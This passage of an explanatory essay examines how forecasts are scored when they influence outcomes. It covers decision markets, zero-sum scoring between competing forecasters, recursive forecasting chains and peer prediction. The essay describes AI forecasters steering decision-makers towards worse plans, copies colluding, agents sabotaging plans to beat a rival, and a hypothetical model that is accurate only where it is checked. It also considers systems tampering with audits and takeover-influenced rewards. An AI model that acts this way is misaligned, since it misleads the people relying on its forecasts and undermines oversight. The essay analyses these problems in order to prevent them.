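The first part measures inaccuracy, and the second comes from the forecast's influence on the event. In Chan's example, the two parts are 0.24 and −0.24 when the forecast is 80%. They cancel, so a forecaster that counts both stays at 80%. A method called stop-gradient deletes the second part, and the remaining 0.24 pushes the forecast down until r = q, at 60%.

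A forecaster can also reach a fixed point by repeatedly revising the forecast to match the probability it produces, as in the earlier bank example. The revisions converge from any starting forecast if a change of one percentage point in the forecast always moves the real probability by less than some fixed fraction of a percentage point.

The table compares these methods with hidden scoring in the earlier examples. It assumes that a bank run has a 20% chance if the newspaper publishes no forecast. The figures in brackets are the real probabilities after people read the forecast.

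| Training objective | Thermostat | Outbreak | Bank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier score | 80% (68%) | 50% (80%) | 100% (95%) |
| Brier score on hidden answers only | 60% (60%) | 80% (25%) | 20% (16%) |
| Fixed-point methods | 60% (60%) | No stable forecast | 10% (10%) or 90% (90%) |

Only the fixed-point methods aim for a forecast that matches what follows.

Another objective is to minimise regret, the gap between the forecaster's score and that of an imaginary rival who knows the real probability after each forecast and is scored on the same outcomes. Under the Brier score, the expected regret is (r − f(r))², the error-only measure described earlier, so the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market settles close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small effect on the price.

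Developers can unknowingly undo these methods if they use reinforcement learning or keep whichever learning procedure gets the best total score. The same happens if a system learns the average score each forecast gets and then picks the one with the best average.

The case for fixed-point objectives rests on proofs. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated only score-maximising forecasts, not forecasters trained on any of the alternatives. Of the forecasts they simulated, those further from the fixed point were almost always less accurate, with a correlation of 0.96.

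### Who chooses among the fixed points?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that separates forecasting from the decision about what to publish. The forecaster learns from a fixed set of data, and the consequences of its published forecasts never affect its training or the choice of which saved version to keep. It can still estimate what would follow from publishing any given number. A separate program selects the number to publish, using written criteria that people can audit.

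In the bank example, the program could choose the fixed point with the lower predicted harm, 10%. Where no fixed point exists, it can pick the forecast closest to the probability that results from it. In the outbreak example, the closest whole-percentage forecast is 51%, which prompts officials to intervene and results in a probability of 25%, 26 points below the forecast.

This argument is also theoretical, and its safety guarantee covers only a single forecaster. Bengio and colleagues leave groups of interacting forecasters to future work. They also allow developers to include later outcomes in a new training run, so after several runs the system would be learning from events that its predecessors had influenced.

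Heitzig would remove the choice as well, because a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to pick among fixed points, which are forecasts that would be accurate if reported. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if reported. The system reports a range determined by a rule fixed in advance instead of picking one of the three.

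Suppose the startup has a 40% chance if the system says nothing. If people's reaction to a range always lies within their reactions to the single numbers in it, one version of the rule gives a range from 10%, the fixed point the founder would reach by asking repeatedly, to that 40%. In a version of the example where uncertainty itself unsettles the founder, a rule that must include all three fixed points gives 10% to 90%, which is even-handed but tells her very little.

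Both rules require information about how people would react to forecasts the system never publishes. Heitzig leaves open how to get this information, since we can only observe what happens after the forecast that was published.

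## What if the forecast decides which claim can be settled?

A manager could ask how likely the thermostat is to ship on time under each available plan, rather than simply whether it will, and then choose the best plan. These conditional forecasts avoid the circularity of forecasts that change what people do, because each one already specifies what people will do. In the outbreak example, forecasts of 80% if officials do nothing and 25% if they intervene can both be correct, even though no unconditional published forecast could be.

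But only one plan goes ahead, so the company can check only that plan's forecast. The forecaster's answers determine which plan the manager chooses, and so which answer gets a score.

### Calling the best plan hopeless

Suppose the company can send the thermostat's parts by air (plan A), with a 70% chance of shipping on time, or by sea (plan B), with a 5% chance. It chooses the plan the system rates higher and computes the Brier score only for that plan.

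If the system is honest, the company chooses A and the system's expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it states 1% for A and an honest 5% for B, the company chooses B and the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The lie cuts the expected penalty by more than three quarters. The company never tries A, so nobody discovers the lie, and the system's record contains an accurate forecast that the thermostat would probably be late.

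With two plans and the Brier score, the system improves its expected score by steering the company to the worse plan whenever the two chances of success add up to less than 100%. For example, it does best by being honest if the chances are 70% and 40%, but by lying if they are 70% and 20%. It therefore gains by steering the company to a hopeless plan unless the best plan is almost certain to succeed. The logarithmic score has the same flaw: the system's expected score is −0.61 if the company chooses A and −0.20 if it chooses B (higher is better).

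In Hudson's intensive care example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecaster who gives a single prediction for such a patient gets the best expected score by predicting exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the care. Asking for separate forecasts with and without the care doesn't help if the hospital scores only the forecast for the option it chooses. With accurate forecasts, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 without the care and 0.16 with it. The forecaster therefore gains by claiming that the care would raise the risk above 90%, so that the hospital withholds it.

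### Why no ordinary scoring rule works

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem isn't specific to the Brier score. They considered a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the action with the best forecast. In this setting, no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee both that the decision-maker takes the best action and that the forecaster is honest about that action.

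With two outcomes, a strictly proper rule gives accurate forecasts a higher expected score at some probabilities than at others. If the rule is symmetric, that score is lowest at 50%. So if A has a 50% chance of success and B has 30%, the forecaster will prefer B under every symmetric strictly proper rule. To get B chosen, the forecaster only has to say that A has a 20% chance, which is lower than B's.

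Betting markets have this problem too. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, people bet on what would happen under each possible action. The decision-maker takes the action with the best price and cancels the bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can profit by lying in such a market.

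In their example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but puts solar's chance at 33%. The market pays traders for improving its forecasts. If the trader corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar bets and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays for the correction. The trader profits from good information about solar by misleading the company into making the worse investment.

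### Trying every action sometimes

To remedy this, Chen and colleagues give every action some chance of being chosen and divide the score by that chance. They compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the rest. But if the assistant divides the mark by the question's chance of being graded, so that a question with a one-in-four chance counts four times as much, every question is worth the same effort.

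Suppose the company takes plan A with probability a and plan B with probability b, where neither is zero. The forecaster states r for A, whose true chance of success is p, and s for B, whose true chance is q. The expected score is

a × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)] / a + b × [(s − q)² + q(1 − q)] / b

The probabilities a and b cancel, leaving the sum of the two ordinary Brier scores. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by making the company more likely to choose one plan, and does best by reporting its true beliefs about both.

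In the example, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575, whichever plan the company favours. Stating 1% for A now adds 0.69², or about 0.48, to the expected penalty. This is true even if the company then takes A only 1% of the time, because the forecaster's score is multiplied by 100 when it does.

That multiplication makes the scores very noisy. Suppose the company takes the better plan, A, 99% of the time and the worse plan, B, 1% of the time. About once in 2,000 decisions, it will take B and the thermostat will ship on time anyway. An honest forecaster then gets a penalty of about 90, whereas the plain Brier penalty is at most 1. The standard deviation of the score is about 2.0, compared with 0.18 if the company always took A and used the plain Brier score. Measuring the forecaster's average score equally precisely would therefore take about 120 times as many decisions.

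The company must also follow through on bad plans. Taking B once in 100 times lowers the thermostat's average chance of shipping on time only from 70% to 69.35%. In the intensive care example, however, the hospital would have to withhold extra care from ten of every 1,000 patients, and about seven more patients would die. The hospital could make the random choice rarer, but Hudson points out that smaller probabilities require more training data. People may also be unwilling to carry out a terrible action because a random draw selected it, and a forecaster that expects them to refuse has no reason to be honest about that action.

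Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest reporting strictly better than any alternative only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about an action that the company will never take. They expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own belief.

The forecasters don't need to know the exact chances in advance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the method to markets in which people trade shares and makes the same point about traders, who need only trust that every action is possible.

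The uncertainty can also come from other forecasters. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes forecasters who report at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Under certain technical conditions, a fixed rule can then make the decision from the reports while the scoring still rewards strict honesty, because no forecaster knows what the decision will be. This wouldn't help a company that asks only one system.

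Dividing the score by the probability removes only the stake that the scoring rule gave the forecaster in the decision. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that this remedy isn't available when the forecaster has its own stake in the decision. For example, if the sea-freight company supplied the forecasting system, the system might favour plan B however carefully the electronics company scored it.

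### Paying for a good recommendation

The company could instead ask the system which plan to take and reward it if the thermostat ships on time. The system would then recommend A, and the company could always follow its advice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show how to get an estimate as well as a recommendation. The company sells the adviser shares in the project at a range of prices. For example, it could take a share that pays $1 if the thermostat ships on time and sell it in tiny slices, at prices that rise evenly from zero to $1 a share. An adviser who believes the chance is 70% buys every slice priced below 70 cents a share, which reveals that belief. If p is the chance it assigns to shipping on time, its expected profit is p²/2 dollars. That is about 25 cents for plan A and a tenth of a cent for plan B, so it recommends A.

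This rule gives the same incentives as the success bonus that Shi and colleagues' work suggests for preventing sabotage. Under both, the expected payment rises with the square of the chance of success. Both rules are asymmetric because they treat shipping on time as better than shipping late, so Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't rule them out.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment ensures a good recommendation from a single adviser, it can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and how much value to expect from it. The company may also want to know how likely a delay of a day is compared with a delay of a month. If it pays for accuracy about that, the adviser again has a reason to recommend whichever plan is easiest to predict. Under one version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an adviser expects a score of 1 for recommending a plan whose bad result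 is certain, but only 0.1 for recommending the best plan if it has ten equally likely results.

With several advisers, the company also has to stop them from betting against the project, because an adviser who profits from its failure has a reason to give bad advice.

Such payments require the company to put a value on each outcome. Hudson considers this difficult in general and adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or is able to report.

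### Two forecasters and one prize

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* avoids both random decisions and a measure of value by making forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the first receives

(r₂ − y)² − (r₁ − y)²

where r₁ and r₂ are their forecasts for the chosen action and y is the outcome. Higher is better, and whatever one gains the other loses. If the action's true chance of success is p, the first forecaster expects

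(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²

The unavoidable part of the Brier score, p(1 − p), cancels out in the difference between the two forecasters' scores. A more predictable action improves both scores by the same amount, so neither forecaster gains an advantage. If both know p and state it, each has an expected relative score of zero whether the company chooses A or B.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the rule is optimistic, so the decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Suppose one forecaster says that A has a 1% chance of success, while the other honestly says 70%. The decision-maker believes the 70% and takes A, and the liar loses by 0.69², or about 0.48.

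If both forecasters call A hopeless, either can gain the same amount by switching to the truth, because its forecast alone is enough to get A chosen. Exaggerating a bad plan's chances doesn't work either. If one forecaster gives B a 90% chance, the company takes B, and a rival who honestly stated 5% outscores that forecaster by 0.85², or about 0.72.

Hudson's theorem generalises this to any number of forecasters from two upwards and any finite list of actions and outcomes. It assumes that:

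- all the forecasters know the true probabilities for every action;
- each chooses the report with the best expected score, taking the others' reports as fixed;
- the underlying scoring rule is symmetric and strictly proper;
- the decision-maker can rank any two sets of probabilities consistently and follows the optimistic rule.

Under these conditions, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get this kind of honesty by accident.

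The guarantee is weaker for actions that the decision-maker doesn't take. Forecasters have no reason to lie about them, but usually have no strict reason to be accurate either. Competition still limits large errors. Suppose B's true chance is 50% and one forecaster states 20%. The other could state 71%, which would get B chosen over A, and win by about 0.05 because its error is 21 points rather than 30.

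A decision-maker could give forecasters a strict reason to be honest about every action by choosing an action they disagree on whenever one exists. But then even a slight accidental difference between their forecasts could leave the company with a terrible plan. In Hudson's safer alternative, the decision-maker randomises only among actions it considers acceptable. Forecasters then have a strict reason to be honest about all of those actions, and the hospital never has to withhold care that a patient clearly needs.

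With two forecasters, a manager who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the two instead, as long as the manager's preferences meet a standard condition that anyone who maximises expected value satisfies. With three or more, one honest forecaster can't always outweigh the rest. The December 2024 version of Hudson's paper proves that averaging still works for larger groups if forecasters can form coalitions, because all the others can then act together to profit from one forecaster's lie.

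### Choosing among many plans

Conditional forecasts remove a forecast's influence only if they describe the action in enough detail. "Send the parts by air" doesn't specify the day or the carrier, so the forecast can still affect those choices. Listing every combination could produce thousands of plans.

Hudson shows that the company wouldn't need to compare every plan. It can divide the list in half, ask what would happen if it continued the search in each half, and keep the better half. Repeating this finds the best of 1,000 plans in about ten comparisons. An even faster method is to ask a forecaster, under an ordinary scoring rule, which plan the company will choose, and then make a single comparison between that plan and all the others.

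These results assume that forecasters can work out where the rest of the search would lead. They reduce the number of questions for the company, but the forecasters may still have to do a lot of work to answer each one.

### The experiments

Hudson tested the idea in the same simulation where neural networks learned to steer a decision-maker towards predictable actions. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities.

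Hudson created the competition in two ways. In the first, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the second, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts, then trained each against the other.

Both methods prevented the manipulation. Accuracy across all eight actions kept improving, as did the decision-maker's results, and the differences from networks trained without competition were statistically significant.

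A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as removing the reward for influence, because two identical forecasts get equal scores whatever action is taken, so training has no signal to favour one action over another. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward did, and led to better results for the decision-maker.

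The findings changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score, added more forecasters, or first trained the network on historical data. But the simulated decision-maker chose at random, with better-looking actions more likely, so the main experiments didn't test the hardest case, in which it always takes the action that looks best. The experiments show that competition can cancel a built-in reward for influence, but they don't show how language models would behave.

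### Copies that expect to agree

Two forecasters' scores always add up to zero, so they can't raise their combined score by colluding. If they care only about their scores, neither has a reason to collude, and each could win by breaking the agreement.

The theorem applies only if each copy of the model treats the other's answer as fixed, and two copies of the same model may not reason this way. If a copy expects the other to give whatever answer it gives, it expects a score of zero whether that answer is true or false. The competition then gives it no reason to be honest or to lie. Hudson acknowledges that ensuring models treat each other's answers as fixed is an unsolved problem.

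Indifference becomes dangerous if the copies care about something besides their scores. If both preferred plan B, they could both report that A is hopeless without losing any score. Either could still gain about 0.48 by reporting honestly, but that might not outweigh its preference for B.

### Forecasters who know different things

Separate models are less likely to reason identically, but they may have different information. Suppose one forecaster has the true chances, while the other has no information and forecasts 50% for both plans. The informed forecaster's expected gain from an honest forecast is the square of its rival's error, which is 0.2² = 0.04 if the company chooses A and 0.45² = 0.2025 if it chooses B.

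If the company averages the forecasts, the informed forecaster can state 1% for A and 5% for B. The averages are then 25.5% and 27.5%, so the company chooses B. With competition, a forecaster no longer gains by favouring predictable actions, but it does gain by favouring the action its rival understands least.

Private information can also give a forecaster a reason to be dishonest about the chosen action. Suppose a forecaster has heard bad news about the air-freight carrier. Its forecast is scored only if the company chooses air freight anyway, and in that case the other forecaster probably knows something good about the carrier. The first forecaster therefore does best by stating a higher probability than its own information supports.

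Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work with private information and now doubts that one exists. Repeated public forecasts might lead the forecasters to share what they know, but one could also mislead the others early and benefit from their mistakes later. According to the published paper, the problem is less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, and the experiments with slightly different forecasts produced no dishonesty. But those differences came from switching off parts of one network, which is a milder test than using two companies' systems that have read different documents.

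The company can avoid this difficulty by dividing the work between two systems. One system recommends a plan and earns a reward if the plan succeeds. The second then forecasts the plan's results and earns an ordinary proper score. Because the company has already chosen the plan, the second system can't affect the choice, so the two systems don't need the same information. The company must still avoid changing the plan in response to the forecast.

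Hudson objects that the first system's reward requires a measure of success, which competition between forecasters doesn't need. But with competition, a manager has to compare probabilities for every possible result of every plan. It may be easier to judge the one result that happens.

### Making a rival wrong

Zero-sum scoring, such as Metaculus's Peer score, gives forecasters no reason to make the world more or less predictable for everyone. But a forecaster that can influence events can gain by causing something its rival doesn't expect.

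If both forecasters know that plan A has a 70% chance of success, one of them can secretly cancel the parts order and forecast 0%. The company still chooses A because of the other forecaster's honest 70%, and the saboteur wins by 0.49. If the saboteur had instead guaranteed success and forecast 100%, it would have won by only 0.09.

Hudson accepts that the method doesn't prevent this, but replies that by default a predictive model can only make predictions. That defence is reasonable for a system that only returns numbers. But a company that gave competing agents access to its email and parts orders would be rewarding them for outcomes their rivals least expected.

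## How can forecasts be scored when the answer comes late or never?

The forecast for a plan that the company rejects never gets a score, and many other useful forecasts get one too late or not at all. The company might ask its system how many thermostats will still work in 2040, but the system's developers can't wait until then to train it. If the company asks how well a cheaper version would have sold, nobody will ever be able to check the answer, because that version was never made.

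When a question resolves late or never, developers can still reward a model's answer by asking a person or another AI model how good it looks. But a model that is rewarded for real outcomes on quick questions and for these judgments on slow ones may learn to be accurate only on the quick ones and to sound convincing on the rest. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* describes an imaginary model called Requiem that behaves this way. Its forecasts for the coming month are better than those of the best human forecasters. When users ask about an election three months away, its argument is more polished but its forecast is worse, and it makes mistakes about intermediate events that it should have been able to predict.

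Training on past long-range questions avoids the wait, but risks the leaked answers described earlier.

### A chain of short forecasts

Arun's proposal, which Redwood Research published in April 2026, replaces one distant forecast with several near ones. For an election on 7 November, the developer asks the model in October who will win. In September the developer asks what the model will say in October, and in August what it will say in September. The developer scores August's answer against September's, September's against October's, and October's against the election result.

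The model receives the reward for each answer about a month later. That is soon enough to motivate what Arun calls a myopic fitness-seeker, a model that mainly aims to score well in the near future. The method would not help with a model that mainly aims to please its users.

The argument for honesty starts from the result and works backwards. In October, the model does best by stating its true belief about the election. In September, a model that takes this into account does best by predicting what that honest October forecast will be, and the same reasoning applies in August. If the model can predict a mistake it would make next month, an equally capable model next month can detect the mistake too and has a reason to avoid it.

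The scoring works only if the result arrives at the end, because otherwise the model could state 90% every month and get a perfect score, whatever the candidate's real chances.

### Four links with numbers

Suppose the electronics company asks on 1 January whether the thermostat will sell 100,000 units by the end of the year. The system forecasts again in April, July and October. If m is the average of the forecasts it might make in April, and v is their variance, a January forecast of r has an expected penalty of

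(r − m)² + v

The best January forecast is therefore m, the mean of the possible April forecasts. For example, if April's forecast is equally likely to be 70% after good spring sales or 50% after poor ones, m is 60% and the variance, v, is 0.01. An honest forecast of 60% scored directly against the year's sales would have an unavoidable penalty of 0.24. Using April's forecast gives an earlier and much less noisy score.

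Temporal difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods, uses the same idea. It updates an estimate V(s) of how good the current situation s is by comparing it with the estimate for the next situation, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here R is any reward received in between, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α sets the size of the update. In the thermostat chain, R is 0 and γ is 1, so the update moves January's forecast a fraction α of the way towards April's. If α is 0.1, a January forecast of 60% followed by an April forecast of 70% becomes 61%.

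Temporal difference learning aims to improve estimates through training, whereas Arun wants to get honest answers from a model that can already forecast well. The developer explains the scoring to the model, which might then answer honestly even before training.

Now suppose the system slightly prefers optimistic answers. It maximises its reward plus 0.1 × r, so it chooses r to maximise −(r − m)² + 0.1r, and the best choice is m + 0.05. Each forecast is five points above the one it expects to make next, and the bias builds up along the chain:

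| Forecast | Target | Honest average | Biased average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | April's forecast | 60% | 80% |
| April | July's forecast | 60% | 75% |
| July | October's forecast | 60% | 70% |
| October | Actual sales | 60% | 65% |

January's forecast is 20 points too high, but the bias adds only 0.0025 to its expected penalty because April's forecast is nearly as wrong. If the company had scored January's forecast against actual sales, the same bias would have added 0.04, so the system would have stated 65%.

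Arun notes that such a bias instead grows exponentially under the logarithmic score. The effect is clearest for unlikely events. If the preference for optimism is worth 0.5 × r, an event with a true chance of 1% gets an average forecast of 2.0% at the last step, and 3.8%, 7.1% and 12.5% at successively earlier steps.

Error caused only by a lack of knowledge does not build up this way. If the system knows little about thermostat sales, the error arises once, in the October forecast, and the earlier forecasts repeat it without adding to it.

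Training corrects a repeated bias much more slowly in the last link than in the earlier ones. Arun expects quick correction because the developer can observe an error at every link, but the last forecast is scored against a yes-or-no result, which is much noisier than another forecast. With the ten-point changes in this example, about 16 chains would be enough to distinguish January's five-point bias from chance, while October's would take nearly 400. Until October's forecast is corrected, training pushes the earlier forecasts toward a biased target.

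### Control of the last reward

Whoever controls the last reward also controls the earlier forecasts. For example, if a new sales director will take over the scoring and count every launch as a success, the forecast that scores best is 100% in both October and January.

Arun worries most about questions on whether AI systems will seize power. A forecaster that expects those systems to control its rewards afterwards would give whatever answer it thought they would reward. Ending the chain just before the takeover doesn't solve this, since rewards given shortly afterwards could still influence the last forecast. Arun therefore recommends the method mostly for events that will resolve well before any loss of control. Another option is to ask about earlier warning signs, such as safety controls starting to fail.

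Developers who keep control of the rewards may still measure the wrong thing. Suppose they ask which auditing technique best detects misaligned AI systems, and judge the techniques by how well they work on models deliberately trained to misbehave. The forecaster then has a reason to recommend a technique that works on these test models, even if it would miss real misalignment.

Like other forecasts that people read, these can be self-fulfilling. If an AI company reads a forecast that its rivals will speed up, it may speed up too. The problem gets harder if the model can also act between forecasts.

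The forecasts also become unreliable if developers use them as a reward to train another AI system. For example, if that system is rewarded according to the forecaster's estimate that it will pass a later audit, it can increase its reward by behaving well or by learning to tamper with the audit. Arun also suggests that a forecaster could collude with its later selves to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious this problem is.

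Finally, the model has to believe the scoring will happen. If it thinks it is only taking a test, it may go back to giving answers that look good. Developers would need a record of keeping such promises, although Arun thinks the method might work almost as well if the model expected the reward only some of the time.

Arun reports no experiment. A basic test could use questions that resolve within a few months. Researchers would tell some copies of a model that each forecast determines the previous forecast's score, and tell other copies that a grader will judge their answers immediately. They would then compare both groups' first forecasts with the actual outcomes.

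### Checking a few answers

Some answers can be found but are too expensive to find every time. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a forecaster still does best by being honest if there is some chance that someone will check. The reasoning is the same as for scoring only a few hidden answers. For example, researchers could ask for forecasts about whether ten scientific studies would replicate, then repeat only one of them.

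*Self-resolving*, a topic page from the prediction market site Manifold, suggests running an expensive trial only some of the time and cancelling the bets on it otherwise. This weakens the reward for good forecasts. If a company checks one answer in ten, overstating a probability by 20 points worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.004, and a grader's preference for confident answers could easily outweigh that.

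Other answers arrive when the reward no longer matters. Lehmann gives the example of an adviser who forecasts whether a firm will go bankrupt and expects to be paid at the end of the quarter. Because the adviser gets paid only if the firm survives, the adviser does best by forecasting a 0% chance of bankruptcy, however large the risk.

### Rewarding agreement

If nobody can ever check the answer, an organiser can score forecasters by comparing their answers with each other. The simplest method pays people whose answers match, which can discourage them from reporting what they don't expect others to know. In Lehmann's example, a person recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph but expects others to see only a lynx. That person does better by answering "lynx", so the organiser doesn't learn the species.

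Peer prediction refines this by rewarding each report for how well it predicts another person's report. Suppose two inspectors examine the same batch of thermostats, which is equally likely to be durable or not. Each inspector has an 80% chance of seeing good signs if the batch is durable and a 20% chance if it isn't. An inspector who sees good signs should expect the other to see them with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and one who sees bad signs should expect this with probability 32%. The organiser converts a report of "good" into a 68% forecast that the other inspector will report "good", and a report of "bad" into a 32% forecast, then computes the forecast's Brier score.

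If the other inspector is honest, an inspector can expect a penalty of 0.22 for being honest and 0.35 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, provided the organiser knows these probabilities and the inspectors' errors are independent.

But if both inspectors always report "good", each gets a penalty of 0.10, less than half the penalty for honesty. Neither gains by changing only their own report, so this is an equilibrium too, and it reveals nothing about the thermostats. In a third equilibrium, both inspectors swap "good" and "bad". Their penalties are the same as for honesty, but the organiser gets the opposite of the truth. More elaborate schemes compare reports across many similar tasks so that giving the same answer every time scores worse.

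Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for use when nobody can verify the reports, and concluded that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. A main reason is that people struggle to understand how their answers affect their pay. A capable AI model may have less trouble with this, but it may also be quicker to find the higher-scoring strategy of always reporting "good".

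### Predicting another group

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which the organiser divides forecasters with good track records into separate groups and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to search carefully for the truth can do well by searching for it too. If the penalty is the squared gap, a forecaster does best by reporting the median they expect from the other group. That matches their own belief only if they expect the other group to reach the same answer.

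Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can state 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these numbers is an equilibrium. Two assumptions rule out the equilibria at 0 and 100 million. The first is that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling and the others know it. The second is that all three expect anyone who does the modelling to reach the same number.

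They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York's Central Park on 30 June 2021. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups had practically the same median error, and both had smaller errors than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the Brier group.

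This is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the superforecasters were a separate panel with a prize for correctly predicting the actual outcomes. The experiment therefore did not test two groups predicting each other, and participants may have treated the panel as a good stand-in for the truth.

A second study did use two groups, each of about a dozen expert forecasters, who estimated in August 2020 how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The groups ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had already recorded almost 317,000 by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact beliefs, though they deviated by only about 15% on average.

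In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios and other topics that are hard to score objectively.

### Markets that settle themselves

A market could pay out according to its own closing price, but then traders would profit from predicting one another, and nothing would connect the price to the question. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The final forecast, x, then stands in for the truth. A forecaster who changed the market's probability from m to r receives

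x ln(r/m) + (1 − x) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m))

A forecaster who moved the probability from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.09 if it is 50%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

They get a flat fee because an early forecaster could otherwise mislead the person who settles the market. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports 49%, but different evidence would have supported 99%. If only one poorly informed person forecasts afterwards and believes every report, reporting 99% raises the final forecast to about 99%. The early forecaster then earns about 0.64 by lying, compared with almost nothing for reporting 49%.

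If many well-informed people forecast after someone lies, their evidence cancels the lie's effect. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when there are enough later forecasters. They assume that forecasters start from the same beliefs, update them rationally, and each have some useful evidence. They also assume that this evidence is independent given the true answer, so that one person's errors don't help predict another's.

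The market has other equilibria besides honest forecasting. If everyone always repeats the same number, nobody gains by deviating, but everyone after the first forecaster earns nothing, which makes this less attractive than honesty. Everyone could also swap "yes" and "no" and earn as much as honest forecasters do. In a version where each forecaster's pay depends on the forecast made a fixed, even number of places later, forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. Basing everyone's pay on the same final forecast prevents this.

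The design also assumes that participants care about their payment. If one in ten wants to push the market for some other reason, there is a one-in-ten chance that one of them makes the final forecast and distorts everyone else's pay. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

### Reports of manipulation

Metaculus has run self-resolving questions, whose outcome depends at least partly on what its users predict. Metaculus' *self resolving question methods* proposes resolving such a question once the crowd's forecast reaches 2% or 98%, and otherwise sending it to a panel of three people. A question that reaches either threshold would still have roughly a 10% chance of going to the panel.

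That small chance of a panel ruling could be enough to correct a crowd that has settled on a false answer. Suppose the crowd's forecast for a false claim is 98%, and v is the chance that a panel would rule "yes". A forecaster should then expect a "yes" with probability 0.9 + 0.1v, which is below 98% unless v is at least 80%. Forecasters who trust the panel to recognise the claim as false would lower their forecasts. If enough of them did so, the crowd's forecast would fall below 98% and the question would certainly go to the panel. This protection fails against people who care more about the ruling than about their scores.

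The evidence that people have manipulated such systems is thin. A reader commenting on *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* mentions at least one case of manipulation on Metaculus's self-resolving questions but gives no details.

The essay itself discusses ReplicationMarkets, which asked people to predict which scientific papers would replicate. The replications lay far in the future, so the organisers also paid for survey answers using peer prediction. The essay raises the suspicion that some participants coordinated on unlikely answers, and it quotes the organisers as saying they had discovered a coordinated "attack" that made up about a third of the surveys in the eighth round. They said it would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, but less than they had feared. This is better evidence than the Metaculus comment because it comes from the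 organisers, but the quotation doesn't explain how they identified the attack or what the participants intended.

### Can copies of one model check each other?

An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a forecaster at little cost and could reward them for agreeing. But copies of one model are unlikely to have the independent evidence that these schemes need. They learned from the same text, so a misconception in one is probably in the others too.

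Honest copies of an AI forecaster could earn high scores for a mistake they share, as could a forecaster whose resolver makes the same errors. By the formula that Hossain and colleagues used for AI judges, 100 copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about two independent forecasters.

Reciprocal scoring would also lose one of its protections. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who finds an obscure article and wonders whether to use it. If each of the 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. Fifty copies of one AI forecaster that run the same searches would tend to find it or miss it together. If they always did, the chance that they all miss it would be 90%, and the forecaster would do better to ignore the article.

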